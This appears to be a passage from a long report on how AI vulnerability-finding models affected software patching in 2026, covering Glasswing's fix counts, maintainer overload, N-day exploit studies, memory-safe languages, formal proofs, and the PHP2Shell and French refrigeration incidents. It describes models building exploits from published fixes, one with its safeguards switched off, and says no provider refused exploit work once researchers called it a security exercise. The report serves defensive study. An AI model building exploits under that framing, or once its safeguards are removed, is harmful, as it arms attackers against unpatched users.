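The dashboard listed 1,596 reports and 97 patches across all severities, according to a copy that Coopersmith (2026) posted to a security mailing list the next day in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. Only 22 of the 1,066 less serious flaws (2%) had been patched, so maintainers were evidently repairing the worst flaws first.

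Anthropic gave reasons to expect a higher count of fixes later. Most reports were still within the 90-day window, and some projects fix flaws without announcing it, so the count probably missed some fixes. It also conceded that the low count reflected a real problem, because its reports were going to people who already had too much to do.

| Date | Candidates | Patched by maintainers | Patched share of candidates |
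|---|---|---|---|
| May 22 | 23,019 | 97 | 0.4% |
| Early September | 26,153 | 421 | 1.6% |
| November 2 | 37,966 | 629 | 1.7% |

A third of the patches in the November total came after early September, and defenders had lost their head start by then. Between May and November, Anthropic and its reviewers reported about 150 flaws a week, and maintainers patched about 23. By November, 4,458 reported flaws had no recorded patch. At that pace, patching them all would take nearly four years, even with no new reports.

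Some of the reported flaws won't need a patch, because they will turn out to be harmless or not to be flaws at all. By November 2, maintainers had patched 12% of everything reported to them, which gives a rough idea of the share of flaws they removed. In the invented program with ten flaws, an attacker who can find half the flaws is almost certain to get in if the defender fixes only 12%. Real projects are probably in better shape, because maintainers favor serious flaws and because many people besides Anthropic find and report them. But even a repair rate several times as high would leave the attacker with a very good chance of getting in.

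### The dispute over 217 fixes

The harshest public assessment of these results is VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Its author, Patrick Garrity, counted only 217 fixes because he used Anthropic's *ledger*, a public list of findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. On November 2 the ledger had 7,349 entries, or 5,276 after Garrity set aside 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn entries. Of these, 217 were marked as fixed, maintainers had received another 4,866, and 193 had not yet been reported.

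The share of flaws repaired depends heavily on which of these numbers goes on the bottom of the fraction:

| Fixes on November 2 | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 217 marked fixed in the ledger | 37,966 candidates | 0.57% |
| 217 marked fixed in the ledger | 5,276 unique ledger entries | 4.1% |
| 629 patched, on the dashboard | 37,966 candidates | 1.7% |
| 629 patched, on the dashboard | 5,087 reports to maintainers | 12.4% |

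Press coverage has sometimes confused these counts. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) puts the 217 at less than 0.5% of all findings and describes the 5,276 entries as validated. But many of those entries are reports that went straight to maintainers without an outside check. Candidates are an even worse basis for comparison, since they include suspected flaws that nobody has examined.

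DIGIT's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Excels at Finding Flaws. Fixes?* (2026) pointed out that the two counts of fixes also differ. The dashboard and the ledger give almost the same number of reports to maintainers, 5,087 and 5,083, so they differ on which of those reports led to a patch. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, had already found 202 fixes in the September ledger and 421 on the dashboard, and suspected that AI had helped compile the ledger without enough human review. VulnCheck's claim that Anthropic recorded just 15 more fixes in two months is true of the ledger, but the dashboard's total rose by 208 over the same period.

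Garrity probably misread the sudden growth in duplicates as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic withheld them. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a second entry for a bug that Anthropic has already logged. If someone outside Anthropic had found the bug first, the entry would be withdrawn instead. Better evidence for his worry is that maintainers had patched 18 of the published findings before Anthropic's report reached them.

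Outside firms confirmed 6,009 of the 6,376 candidate bugs they reviewed, or 94.2%, but that figure includes bugs that other people had already reported and bugs that the maintainers don't intend to fix. Anthropic says the number of patches is a more reliable measure of impact, although it lags. Maintainers also rated the bugs as less severe than Claude did. Among findings that both had rated by September, Claude put 91.5% in the top two severity grades, while maintainers put 51.3% there.

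VulnCheck also argues that attackers have hardly used these flaws. It linked 442 entries in the CVE list, the standard public catalog of vulnerabilities, to Anthropic. Those were about 0.5% of the year's entries, and attackers had exploited only two of the 442. This could mean that the flaws were never very useful to attackers, but a successful repair program would also lead to few attacks, because it would fix flaws before anyone exploited them.

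VulnCheck sells information about vulnerabilities, which gives it a reason to show that a free public list is incomplete. Anthropic sells the model that found the flaws, and it decides what to disclose. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, June 2026) that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details. Anthropic has partly answered the objection about trust by giving each ledger entry a *hash*, a short code computed from the full description of the flaw. When Anthropic later publishes the description, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the company hasn't rewritten the description. Outsiders can't yet check how serious the unpublished flaws are.

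The ledger and the dashboard cover only open-source projects, so they leave out Mozilla's 271 fixes and any repairs the other partners made to their own products. Judging Glasswing by 217 fixes therefore omits the part of the project that probably worked best.

### What the reports look like to the people who receive them

Maintainers had trouble with AI-written reports before Glasswing began. In March 2026, Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* described inboxes full of reports that lacked details and pointed to no real error. Maintainers could at least learn to discard such reports.

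Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a data transfer tool that a huge number of other programs use. According to his blog post *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026), other companies' AI tools, including OpenAI's Codex Security, had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in curl in the eight to ten months before Mythos Preview examined it. Mythos Preview then reported five flaws, of which three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a real vulnerability. The list may be short partly because so many bugs had already been fixed, which would be good news for defenders. Anthropic later found a more significant vulnerability in curl, which the project fixed in October.

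By then, Stenberg considered AI-assisted reports typically accurate but much too wordy (*ignore the slop*, 2026). When people urged him to ignore anything produced with AI's help, he replied that ignoring a real vulnerability leaves users exposed, however it was found, and that some customers pay for secure releases. More accurate reports therefore made more work for him, because someone has to act on them.

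Two days earlier, Stenberg (2026) had announced in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that, from October 26, anyone reporting a flaw of low or medium severity would have to post it publicly. Only more serious reports would stay private. He described all the key maintainers as overloaded and saw no end to the reports. Over 90% of submissions in the preceding years had been below high severity, so the change moves most of the work into the open, where other people can help. It also shows minor flaws to attackers before anyone has fixed them, and flaws that are harmless separately can sometimes combine into a harmful one. Curl is accepting that risk to save its maintainers' time for the most serious flaws.

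### Anthropic's answer to the backlog

Anthropic agrees that human capacity is the limiting factor. Its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), published on October 8, reported over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities, of which reviewers had checked about 6,000. By November 2, there were roughly 9,000 more candidates but only about 400 more reviews.

Anthropic's solution is OSS Scanner, a free service that periodically scans a project with the company's strongest models and sends the results straight to the maintainers, without human review. It is based on OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that has continuously tested important open-source projects since 2016. Anthropic also stopped requiring human review of its findings for maintainers who wanted all of them. By October it had sent these maintainers nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports, although the November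 dashboard lists 3,225, after Anthropic removed duplicates and some withdrawn findings.

Curl joined at the end of October. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that an automated email delivered 45 supposed vulnerabilities on November 5. The scanner had rated one of them medium and 44 low, and it also listed 23 ordinary bugs. Each finding came with a write-up and a way to reproduce the problem, and many included a suggested patch. Of the 34 whose status Garrity could see on November 9, curl had decided on 25, rejecting 19 as vulnerabilities and confirming six as low severity.

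The result is weak evidence about the accuracy of reports that outside firms check, because the reports sent to curl had skipped that check and nearly all were minor to begin with. A rejected report may also describe a real bug that poses no security risk. Stenberg noted that curl had asked for the scan, and thought somebody else with a capable model would probably have reported the same flaws anyway. But without Anthropic's own review, the work fell to curl's maintainers, who had to make 25 decisions to find six minor vulnerabilities.

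Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page recommends the service to projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. This is sensible, but it means the service is least suited to the projects furthest behind on repairs.

### Where the repairs get stuck

On November 2, there was a backlog at each stage. More than 31,000 candidates had not been through outside review. Reviewers had confirmed about 4,100 findings that they hadn't passed on to maintainers, some because other people had already reported them and many for lack of time. Another 4,458 reports had no recorded patch, and maintainers hadn't yet replied to about 1,450 of the reports they had received.

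If the six firms doubled their staff, they would mostly move the backlog to maintainers, who would receive more reports than they could handle even sooner. Several maintainers had already asked Anthropic to slow down. High or critical flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average.

The same mismatch appeared in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that OpenAI spent about $1.2 million in mid-October running an unreleased model on the kernel. The model found 2,300 candidate bugs, reproduced 1,700 and built 948 working exploits that let an ordinary user take full control of a machine, at about $1,279 per exploit. During the ten-day run, other contributors patched more than 100 bugs of this type and were publicly discussing about 300 more. OpenAI said it was reporting its findings and submitting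 patches, starting with the most critical. The kernel has far more paid developers than most open-source projects, but they still couldn't patch flaws nearly as fast as one company's model found them.

Systems can remain vulnerable after a patch is released. An Anthropic researcher reported a Linux kernel flaw that could let an attacker take over certain servers remotely without logging in. Kernel developers released a four-line fix in mid-October, but on October 31 Ubuntu and Red Hat, two companies that package Linux for other organizations, still listed their versions as vulnerable. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins counted about 2.1 million servers that might be exposed and saw what looked like people searching for them. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once the project releases a fix, so such a flaw would already be among the 629 while those servers remained open to attack.

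AI could speed up some of this work. Models already write many of the suggested patches, and companies that control their own code have used them to good effect. The hard part for open source is getting maintainers to accept a patch from someone they don't know. Phil Estes, an Amazon Web Services engineer interviewed in Higgins's *Open-source maintainers have thankless—but essential—jobs*, considers this step the tricky one because open source has always depended on trust between people. A maintainer who merges a stranger's patch unread could let in an accidental or deliberate flaw. Reading it carefully takes time, whether a person or a model wrote it.

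AI companies have paid for some of this work. The Atlantic Council describes $12.5 million in grants that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others funded in March 2026 to help maintainers sort and fix what the new tools find. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes a $35 million fund for securing open-source software, provided as credits for using Claude, on top of $4 million in earlier donations. Maintainers can use the credits to have a model sort reports and draft fixes, but the credits don't provide the income a volunteer would need to leave a day job and review them.

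## Can protection outlast the lead?

A flaw repaired during the lead stays repaired after the lead ends, at least on machines that received the fix. But each fix removes only one flaw. Installing fixes sooner helps against every flaw that developers repair, as long as somebody keeps up the pace. Changing how people write software can prevent a whole class of mistakes, including ones nobody has found yet. Isolating important machines limits the damage even when an attacker gets in.

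### How a published fix helps attackers

Security researchers call a flaw that is already public an *N-day*. The published fix shows attackers where to look, but building an attack from it used to take experts weeks. The 2017 WannaCry attack came 59 days after Microsoft released a fix for the flaw it exploited.

*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of this work Anthropic's models could do. For each of 18 fixes to the part of Firefox that runs code from web pages, a model received the changed lines and copies of the program from before and after the fix, but not Mozilla's private bug report. Mythos Preview built working exploits for eight of the 18. It finished the first in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. Opus 4.8, which was publicly available, built two with its safeguards switched off.

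The researchers then tested the models on 21 fixes to the Windows kernel. Microsoft doesn't publish the source code, so the models had to work from the compiled program. Mythos Preview again built eight exploits, each giving an ordinary user full control of the machine, at an average cost of about $2,000. No other model built any. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as unlikely or less likely to be exploited, and Mythos Preview could trigger 13 of those 14. Administrators who use these ratings to decide which fixes can wait may therefore be leaving dangerous flaws unpatched.

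The Firefox test covered only one component, so the models didn't have to get past the full browser's other protections. A real attacker would also have to find targets, reach them and avoid detection. In June, when Xiao and colleagues published their results, only vetted defenders had Mythos Preview.

By October, anyone could download a model that did similar work. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment with GLM-5.3. Mozilla publishes many fixes in Firefox's source code before it ships them to users. The researchers gave GLM-5.3 only what was public when each version of Firefox came out, and up to 48 hours to find a way to break into it.

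GLM-5.3 compromised all six versions that Mozilla released between September 17 and October 26. Opening a malicious page would have been enough to let the attacker read files on the user's computer. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. The researchers told the model that the work was a security exercise, and no provider, including Z.ai, refused or blocked the work.

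The $1,000 excludes setup costs. Epoch AI spent over $100,000 on the Firefox research, including preliminary tests and a realistic environment for the attacks. It also spent around $100,000 on similar attacks against Google's Chrome, and none succeeded. The researchers don't take this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better prompts or a stronger open-weight model might succeed.

Both studies complicate the case for giving defenders the stronger model. A lagging model may be too weak to find a flaw, but once a frontier system has found it and a developer has published the fix, the lagging model only has to understand the fix. Programs like Glasswing therefore give attackers more clues as they produce more fixes. Microsoft's largest-ever update, in October, addressed more than 1,400 flaws, many of them apparently discovered with help from Claude, according to the Center for AI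 Safety's newsletter. Leaving the flaws unfixed would be worse, but installing each fix is now urgent.

### Installing fixes sooner

A fix can be late because the developer hasn't shipped it or because the user hasn't installed it. For the 18 fixes in the Anthropic study, the median wait between publication in Firefox's source code and release to users was 19 days, which users could not have avoided by updating promptly.

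Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week. If fixes become public at random times during the week and each goes into the next release, an attacker who needs two days to build an exploit will have it ready before the release for five-sevenths (71%) of the fixes. For an attacker who needs 12 hours, the share is 93%. Ament and colleagues therefore recommend keeping security fixes private until they are ready to ship. They also advise against publishing several fixes together if an attacker could combine the flaws. Secrecy is harder for open-source projects, which do much of their work in public. The Windows results suggest that closed source code gives less protection than it used to.

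Owners take much longer than browser makers to patch flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* reports that the credit rating agency found organizations took a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting and 107 days to patch others. Moody's data are from February 2026, so organizations may have sped up since. IT Brew's *By the numbers* reports that the telecoms company Verizon found a median of 43 days for exploited flaws, up from 32 a year earlier. The two companies used different data, which may explain much of the gap.

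Attackers move faster than even Verizon's figure. Rapid7, a security company, tracked 43 serious flaws that attackers began exploiting in the third quarter of 2026. On average, exploitation started three days after disclosure, according to Help Net Security's *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (2026).

Installing fixes faster would leave far fewer machines exposed at the end of a five-month lead, as the earlier calculation showed, but it helps much less in the first days after a fix comes out. If an exploit is ready two days after the fix, 98% of machines are still exposed when the median installation time is 87 days, and 97% when it is 43.

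Fixes also don't arrive at a steady rate. Verizon says that, at best, organizations repair 30% to 40% of exploited flaws in the first week. Alex Pinto, who co-wrote the report, said it was impossible to tell people to patch faster because they already had more patches than they could apply. Some organizations depend on other companies to manage their systems and apply patches. In a survey by ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, 45% of such companies took more than three months to apply critical patches to critical systems, according to Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026). ENISA expects that some providers of essential services may have to let software install fixes without a person's approval, although an automatic update can break the system.

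A researcher's team used Claude to turn a fix for Drupal, a system for building websites, into a working attack in 51 minutes, with one human intervention. The researcher's SC Media commentary, *In the AI era, the pre-patch window needs its own security playbook*, recommends treating "unpatched and mitigated" as a separate state from "unpatched and exposed". An owner who can't install a fix today may still be able to switch off the affected feature or restrict who can reach it, but someone must already have the authority to do that when an emergency begins.

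### Removing a whole class of flaw

Many of the worst flaws are *memory errors*. A program written in C or C++ can try to store 200 characters in a space meant for 100, and the extra characters overwrite whatever comes next in memory. An attacker who controls those characters may be able to make the program run the attacker's instructions. The two PHP flaws of October were memory errors.

Languages such as Rust prevent most of these mistakes. Rust's compiler, which translates a programmer's code into machine instructions, rejects code that might misuse memory unless the programmer explicitly marks it as an exception. Xiao and colleagues think moving critical components to such languages is a more durable answer than faster patching, because it reduces the number of flaws. The protection doesn't require defenders to find the flaws first, so it keeps working after attackers get better models.

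The obstacle is the enormous amount of existing C and C++ code. CHERI, a project led by the University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI International, tries to avoid rewriting it by changing the processor. In an ordinary chip, a program refers to memory by its address alone. CHERI attaches limits to each address, and the chip blocks any access outside them. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Formal CHERI* (2022) says that existing C and C++ programs need only minimal changes to run on CHERI. lowRISC, which develops open chip designs, says in *Groundbreaking Formal Verification Further Enhances the Quality of CHERIoT-Ibex* (2025) that a version for small devices blocks over two thirds of memory flaws. However, owners have to buy new hardware to use CHERI.

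Neither approach stops *logic errors*, in which the program uses memory correctly but does the wrong thing. If a website lets any customer open any other customer's invoices, rewriting it in Rust won't fix that. Tools that enforce safety can also have logic errors. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models found previously unknown bugs in the Rust compiler and in the part of Linux that checks small programs before letting them run inside the kernel.

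### Proving that code is safe

*Formal verification* can rule out logic errors as well, if somebody can state exactly what the program should do. A tester might check a cash machine by withdrawing $50 and then $100, while a proof can show that no withdrawal leaves the account below zero. Someone writes the rule in mathematical language, then proves step by step that the program's code obeys it.

People have been able to do this for decades, but it takes a lot of work. The proofs for seL4, an operating-system kernel, and CompCert, a compiler, each took many person-years. AI could now write the proofs, and users wouldn't have to trust the AI, because a separate program checks every step. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes how this works in Lean, a language for writing proofs. The core of the checker is small, and programmers have written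 versions of it in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others. In November 2026 Lean's checker accepted a mathematical proof of roughly 17 million lines, too long for any person to read.

The largest test on ordinary software came in October 2026, when Anthropic and the verification company Theorem used Claude on 123 open-source libraries. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* reports that Claude turned the projects' existing automated tests into precise rules. It then wrote proofs that 239 entry points, the places where other software calls a library, would not crash under stated conditions. The proof checker Rocq confirmed the proofs. The work also exposed hundreds of hidden errors. One, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than two gigabytes of memory, so ordinary testing was unlikely to find it. Claude fixed errors it found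 and wrote new proofs for the repaired code.

The proofs apply to programs that do one thing at a time on one family of processors, RISC-V, in a simulated version of Linux. Most servers run many tasks at once on other processors. The rules were also modest, and proving that a library doesn't crash doesn't show that it keeps customers' data separate.

A smaller case shows where flaws remain when a proof is sound. The developers of lean-zip, a file compression program, proved that its compression works correctly. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) quotes the results of a test that ran the program 105 million times and found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code. The tester found two bugs outside the proofs. One was in the supporting software that every Lean program relies on. The other was in the part that opens archives, which nobody had verified,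 according to kirancodes.me's *log who watches the watchers*. A 156-byte file that listed an impossibly large size could crash the program.

Sundararajan, a computer scientist at IIT Delhi who works on formal verification, calls the difficulty of stating the right rule the "intent capture" problem. Someone has to judge whether the mathematics matches what the developers meant, because a checker can't. Anthropic's research on logic errors gives a rough idea of how much the rule matters. Mythos 5 reviewed old versions of four programs for 21 known errors, according to Help Net Security. It found 11 when it had to work out the rules itself and 20 when the researchers supplied them. For most software, no one has written down what the program should do.

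Proof is most valuable for things that nobody can repair later. A mistake in a chip's basic design appears in every chip built to that design, and Light Blue Touchpaper warns that fixing it after sale is quite likely impossible. Researchers at Oxford, Cambridge and lowRISC therefore proved that the CHERI chip for small devices performs the memory operations its specification requires. They did this on the design, where mistakes are easy to correct.

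### Can defenders run out of flaws to fix?

If programs contain a limited number of flaws, a strong enough effort might remove nearly all of them, leaving a weaker model with nothing to find. The history of *fuzzers*, which feed programs huge numbers of random inputs, offers some hope. Anthropic recalls that people worried fuzzers would help attackers, and at first they did, but fuzzers later became a standard part of defense through services such as OSS-Fuzz.

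But developers keep writing new code. Suppose a program starts with 1,000 flaws. Each month, defenders remove a share r of the flaws and developers add n new ones. The number of flaws then falls towards n/r and levels off, because there developers add as many flaws as defenders remove.

| New flaws each month (n) | Share removed each month (r) | Flaws after one year | Flaws in the long run (n/r) |
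|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 115 | 50 |
| 20 | 20% | 162 | 100 |
| 20 | 40% | 52 | 50 |
| 0 | 20% | 69 | 0 |

If AI doubled both the rate of new flaws and the rate of repair, the long-run total would stay at 50. In this example, the total reaches zero only when developers stop adding flaws, which memory-safe languages and proofs can achieve for particular classes of error.

AI-written code could raise n. The security company TrendAI warns that language models learn from public code full of insecure habits and often reproduce known flaws, according to IT Brew's *Old vulnerabilities continue to be a blind spot for organizations* (2026). TrendAI sells protection against such flaws, and its warning doesn't include a comparison with human-written code. Developers can also use models to check new code before release, which would lower n.

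The example also assumes that defenders can eventually find every flaw, but each new model has found flaws that earlier ones missed. In *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (2026), Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues report that Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks. Mythos Preview then found many more. In October, GLM-5.3's attacks on the latest versions of Firefox still relied on an unpublished flaw, as well as flaws that Mozilla's fixes revealed. Mozilla patched the unpublished flaw on October 27, after Epoch AI reported it, which should make similar attacks harder.

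Logic errors show the same pattern. When nobody supplied the rules, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 known errors, Opus 4.5 found five and Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some of the improvement may come from memory, since newer models recognized many of the older errors from their training. Of the nine errors that no model recognized, the three models found zero, one and five, respectively. The reviews also found 316 other bugs in the same old versions, 127 of them new to the maintainers.

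As in the ten-flaw program, defenders can be safe without finding every flaw if they stay ahead of what attackers' models can find. The number of remaining flaws also matters, even if each one is hard to find. If 50 flaws remain and an attacker has a 1% chance of finding each, the attacker has a 39% chance of finding at least one.

After the PHP attacks, the Anthropic engineer Jason Clinton wrote that things would get much worse before they got better, and that defenders needed to hold on for about 18 months. But the Center for AI Safety quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that he no longer expects people to be able to patch every bug, and that they will have to "completely switch the defense model". He suggested that AI might find flaws that people don't normally expect hackers to find, such as flaws in hardware.

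### When nobody can install a fix

On the night of October 11, 2026, attackers changed the settings of refrigeration systems in French supermarkets. Food spoiled, and some shops reported fires. The finance minister told Parliament the attack had affected about 700 of the country's 10,000 supermarkets, according to Hindustan Times' *Cyberattack targets refrigerators at French supermarkets*. Danfoss, the Danish company that supplied the software, said most of the affected systems were older products that no longer received updates. One of them, the AK-SC355, had been phased out in 2016.

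Claroty, an industrial security company, then tested how much AI could help with such an attack, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a newer Danfoss controller in a laboratory. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *28 minutes et 6 dollars* reports that the researchers gained full control in 28 minutes with about $6 of AI use. Claude worked from flaws that Claroty had already found and described in August, and the researchers had to redirect it when it followed a false lead. The test shows that an attacker may not need anything like a frontier system. In the Anthropic study, Sonnet 4.6 built one Firefox exploit, while Mythos Preview built eight. Claroty's test doesn't show that the French attackers used AI, and nobody has publicly established how they got in.

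A stronger model can do little for a controller whose maker has stopped writing fixes. Danfoss repaired the newer version of its refrigeration controller, but the repair apparently didn't cover the older version, according to ITPro's *French fridges hacked in country-wide supermarket attack*. Owners also hesitate to install available fixes because refrigeration has to run day and night. Claroty's Jason Pearce says in Information Age's *French fridge hacks could 'absolutely' happen in Australia* that testing a patch and scheduling the change can take weeks or longer. Because patching is slow, old flaws stay useful to criminals. TrendAI found that 70% of the exploits people asked for on underground markets between January 2023 and January 2026 were for flaws more than two years old.

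Isolation can protect such machines without a fix. Amir Preminger, Claroty's chief technology officer, advises owners to keep critical devices off the public internet and to segment their networks so that someone who breaks into one part can't reach the rest. He says that patching alone doesn't make it safe to connect a device to the internet, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *French Supermarket Cyber-Attack Impacts More Refrigeration Controllers*. Shops connect their refrigerators partly because European food rules require timestamped temperature records and an alarm. But a shop could send out its temperature readings without letting anyone on the internet change the settings.

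The same idea works inside a single computer. GLM-5.3 exploited a memory error in Firefox, but the browser's protections kept it from reading a user's files until it added further steps to get past them. CHERI can also divide a program into compartments, so that a flaw in the part that displays images doesn't expose the part that holds passwords. These barriers have flaws too, but an attacker has to get past all of them.

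The damage also depends on how quickly someone notices and responds. The manager of one Intermarché store thought the attack had begun at about 11 p.m., but nobody noticed until a delivery driver found the stock room flooded at 4 a.m. The temperature had reached 50°C and set off the sprinklers. Coopérative U, another chain, said attackers had hit 80 of its 2,000 stores and that most of them had kept their food cold. Its chief executive credited the staff's quick response. Technicians elsewhere had to inspect and restore systems one site at a time.

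On October 12, France's cybersecurity agency warned operators not to expose these controls to the internet. Outlook India's *The Cold War In Europe's Supermarkets* reports that similar incidents followed in at least nine European countries in November. Taking a controller off the internet requires neither AI nor a lead over attackers, but the owner has to know that it's connected and find another way to maintain it.

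## What happened once a comparable model was public?

The attack on French supermarkets came about six weeks after Z.ai let anyone download GLM-5.3. Several other serious incidents became public over the next two weeks, and some people began to call the month Black October. Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from the public in April because of what it could do, but by September a similar model was available to everyone. That makes the autumn of 2026 a messy natural experiment. The season's largest incident began with defenders, who were using models stronger than GLM-5.3.

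### Ten weeks of repair

Researchers named two flaws in how PHP manages memory PHP2Shell. In the first, a request that reaches its memory limit can make PHP stop before it has finished setting up its records of that request, and PHP's clean-up code may then treat the incomplete records as valid. In the second, information about one request can survive after PHP has released the memory that held it, so a later request may use it by mistake. According to PHP's *News Archive* (2026), either flaw could let someone run code on a server without logging in. Because the flaws are in PHP itself, a website could be exposed even if its own code had no errors.

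People had some warning of the flaw. Mother Jones, citing the Wall Street Journal, says researchers noted this type of flaw decades ago, thought it too difficult to exploit and largely forgot about it. The PHP Foundation, the nonprofit that funds PHP's development, dates the first signs of this particular flaw to 2024, when the security company Quarkslab did PHP's first outside audit in years. According to ABC Color's *Desarrollador PHP urge usar parches para corregir vulnerabilidades críticas en servidores* (2026), PHP's security team then tried several fixes, but the work kept stalling for months because the team feared releasing a wrong one and had many other duties.

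Calif, a small Californian security company, began auditing PHP with OpenAI's models on July 30, 2026, at the Foundation's request, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026). On August 11, Calif reported a way to turn the 2024 problem into a remote attack, and OpenAI's researchers reported the same root cause that day. Wiz began a separate investigation on August 19 and reported its findings on August 24. Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol to find the flaws and an unreleased OpenAI model to exploit them, according to DT Next's *AI Discovered a Critical Security Flaw Underpinning Websites*.

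Three teams reached the same part of PHP within two weeks. This is evidence against the old view that researchers rarely find the same flaws, though it is weaker because Calif and OpenAI were using the same company's models. If defenders with similar tools find the same flaws, attackers with similar tools might too. The fix took 71 days from Calif's report because it required major changes to PHP's engine, and GLM-5.3 was public for about the last seven weeks of that time.

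The PHP repair therefore continued well after the head start on Mythos Preview's abilities had ended. But the lead that mattered was that of GPT-5.6 Sol and its unreleased successor over whatever attackers had, and the repair may have been finished before that lead ended. OpenAI calls a period when defenders have such a lead the "Defender's Window", a term it introduced after its own agents broke into Hugging Face.

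Tom's Hardware objects that if nobody could exploit the flaws without AI, they were effectively harmless until AI-assisted researchers worked out how. The objection would be stronger if only defenders had capable models. Once several groups could have found the attack, leaving PHP alone would have meant hoping that none of them looked for it.

### The leak

PHP planned to release the fixes at 14:00 UTC on October 22. Distributors, the companies that package PHP for their own users, received them in advance so that everyone could update at once. But each organization told about a flaw early might leak it. If 20 organizations know and each independently has a 1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is 18%. With 100 organizations, it is 63%.

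The times in this table come from Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026), The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell* (2026) and Infosecurity Magazine.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| October 17 | Amazon records an attempt to exploit the flaws |
| October 20, about 15:00 | The flaws' catalog numbers begin to spread online, without technical details |
| October 20, 19:33 | PHP announces that it will release the fixes a day early |
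| October 20, about 20:00 | Calif mistakenly publishes a video of its attack working, and copies spread |
| October 21, about 02:00 | Amazon records the first of several new exploits |
| October 21, 07:41 | Chainguard, a distributor, publishes software containing the fixes |
| October 21, 14:00 | PHP releases the fixes to everyone |

The Foundation accused Chainguard of disregarding weeks of coordination, because attackers could study its files for more than six hours while most users had no fix. But someone was trying exploits before Chainguard published anything, so its mistake can't explain all the early attacks.

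The unexplained attempt on October 17 came from an address on a commercial anonymizing network and reached a *honeypot*, a decoy server that Amazon runs to watch attackers. Amazon doesn't know how the attacker got details of the flaws, according to its statement in TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (2026). Someone in the circle of trusted organizations may have leaked them, or the attacker may have found the flaws independently. Xataka's *Los fallos críticos de PHP acaban de hacerse públicos* points out that there is no proof AI was responsible.

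Once the fixes were out, the US National Security Agency told owners who couldn't install them immediately to take their systems offline. Japan's prime minister asked the public to act that night. French government offices, the Dutch national cyber security center and the University of Vienna had already taken websites down to prepare, so people lost services even where nobody had broken in.

Many owners had no patch to install, because PHP's developers patch only versions 8.2 to 8.5. The security company Mallory found that 59% of the roughly 1.5 million internet-facing machines that reported a PHP version were running an older one. Their owners had to upgrade PHP, which can break a website written for the old version, or take the machines offline.

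OpenAI responded with a plan for similar emergencies, described in Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (2026). Maintainers would first confirm the flaw, build a fix, and use frontier models to look for ways around it. They would then tell the organizations that need time to prepare, then governments, then more distributors and operators. After the fix is released, everyone involved would keep helping owners install it. OpenAI asked for advice on how long to keep flaws secret and how to weigh early warnings against the risk of leaks. A long period of secrecy also gives a lagging model more time to find the flaw.

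### Attempts and successes

Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the next 45 minutes, hundreds of thousands within two hours and eventually millions. These counts are a poor measure of damage, since one person with a script can send the same useless request to a million sites. Cisco's security researchers found that most of the activity they saw was scanning, or checking whether machines might be vulnerable. The security company Sophos initially reported a successful break-in at a customer, then withdrew the claim on October 22 after finding only scanning and a few failed attempts, according to ConsumerAffairs' *PHP security update*. Wiz saw no fully successful attempts in its own data, according to Hacktron.

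The first well-documented successes came on October 24, when Adel Karimi, who works on security at the AI company Perplexity, watched attackers run commands 35 times on three of his decoy servers. They used up PHP's memory, obtained about 800 kilobytes of its internal data and used it to work out where to aim the attack. But Karimi had made the decoys easier to attack, for example by limiting the web server to a single process, according to Clubic's *PHP2Shell*. His result confirmed that the method could work but didn't show how often it would work on ordinary servers.

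A few days later, Dream, a security company, reported that a group it suspected of working for the Chinese state had taken over 24 Palo Alto Networks firewalls and a server that managed such firewalls. The firewalls' management pages run on PHP. According to Clubic's *PHP2Shell*, the attackers found about 19,000 of the firewalls on the internet, identified the software version of about 5,000, and selected 240 in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea that their exploit could handle. They succeeded against 24 of those.

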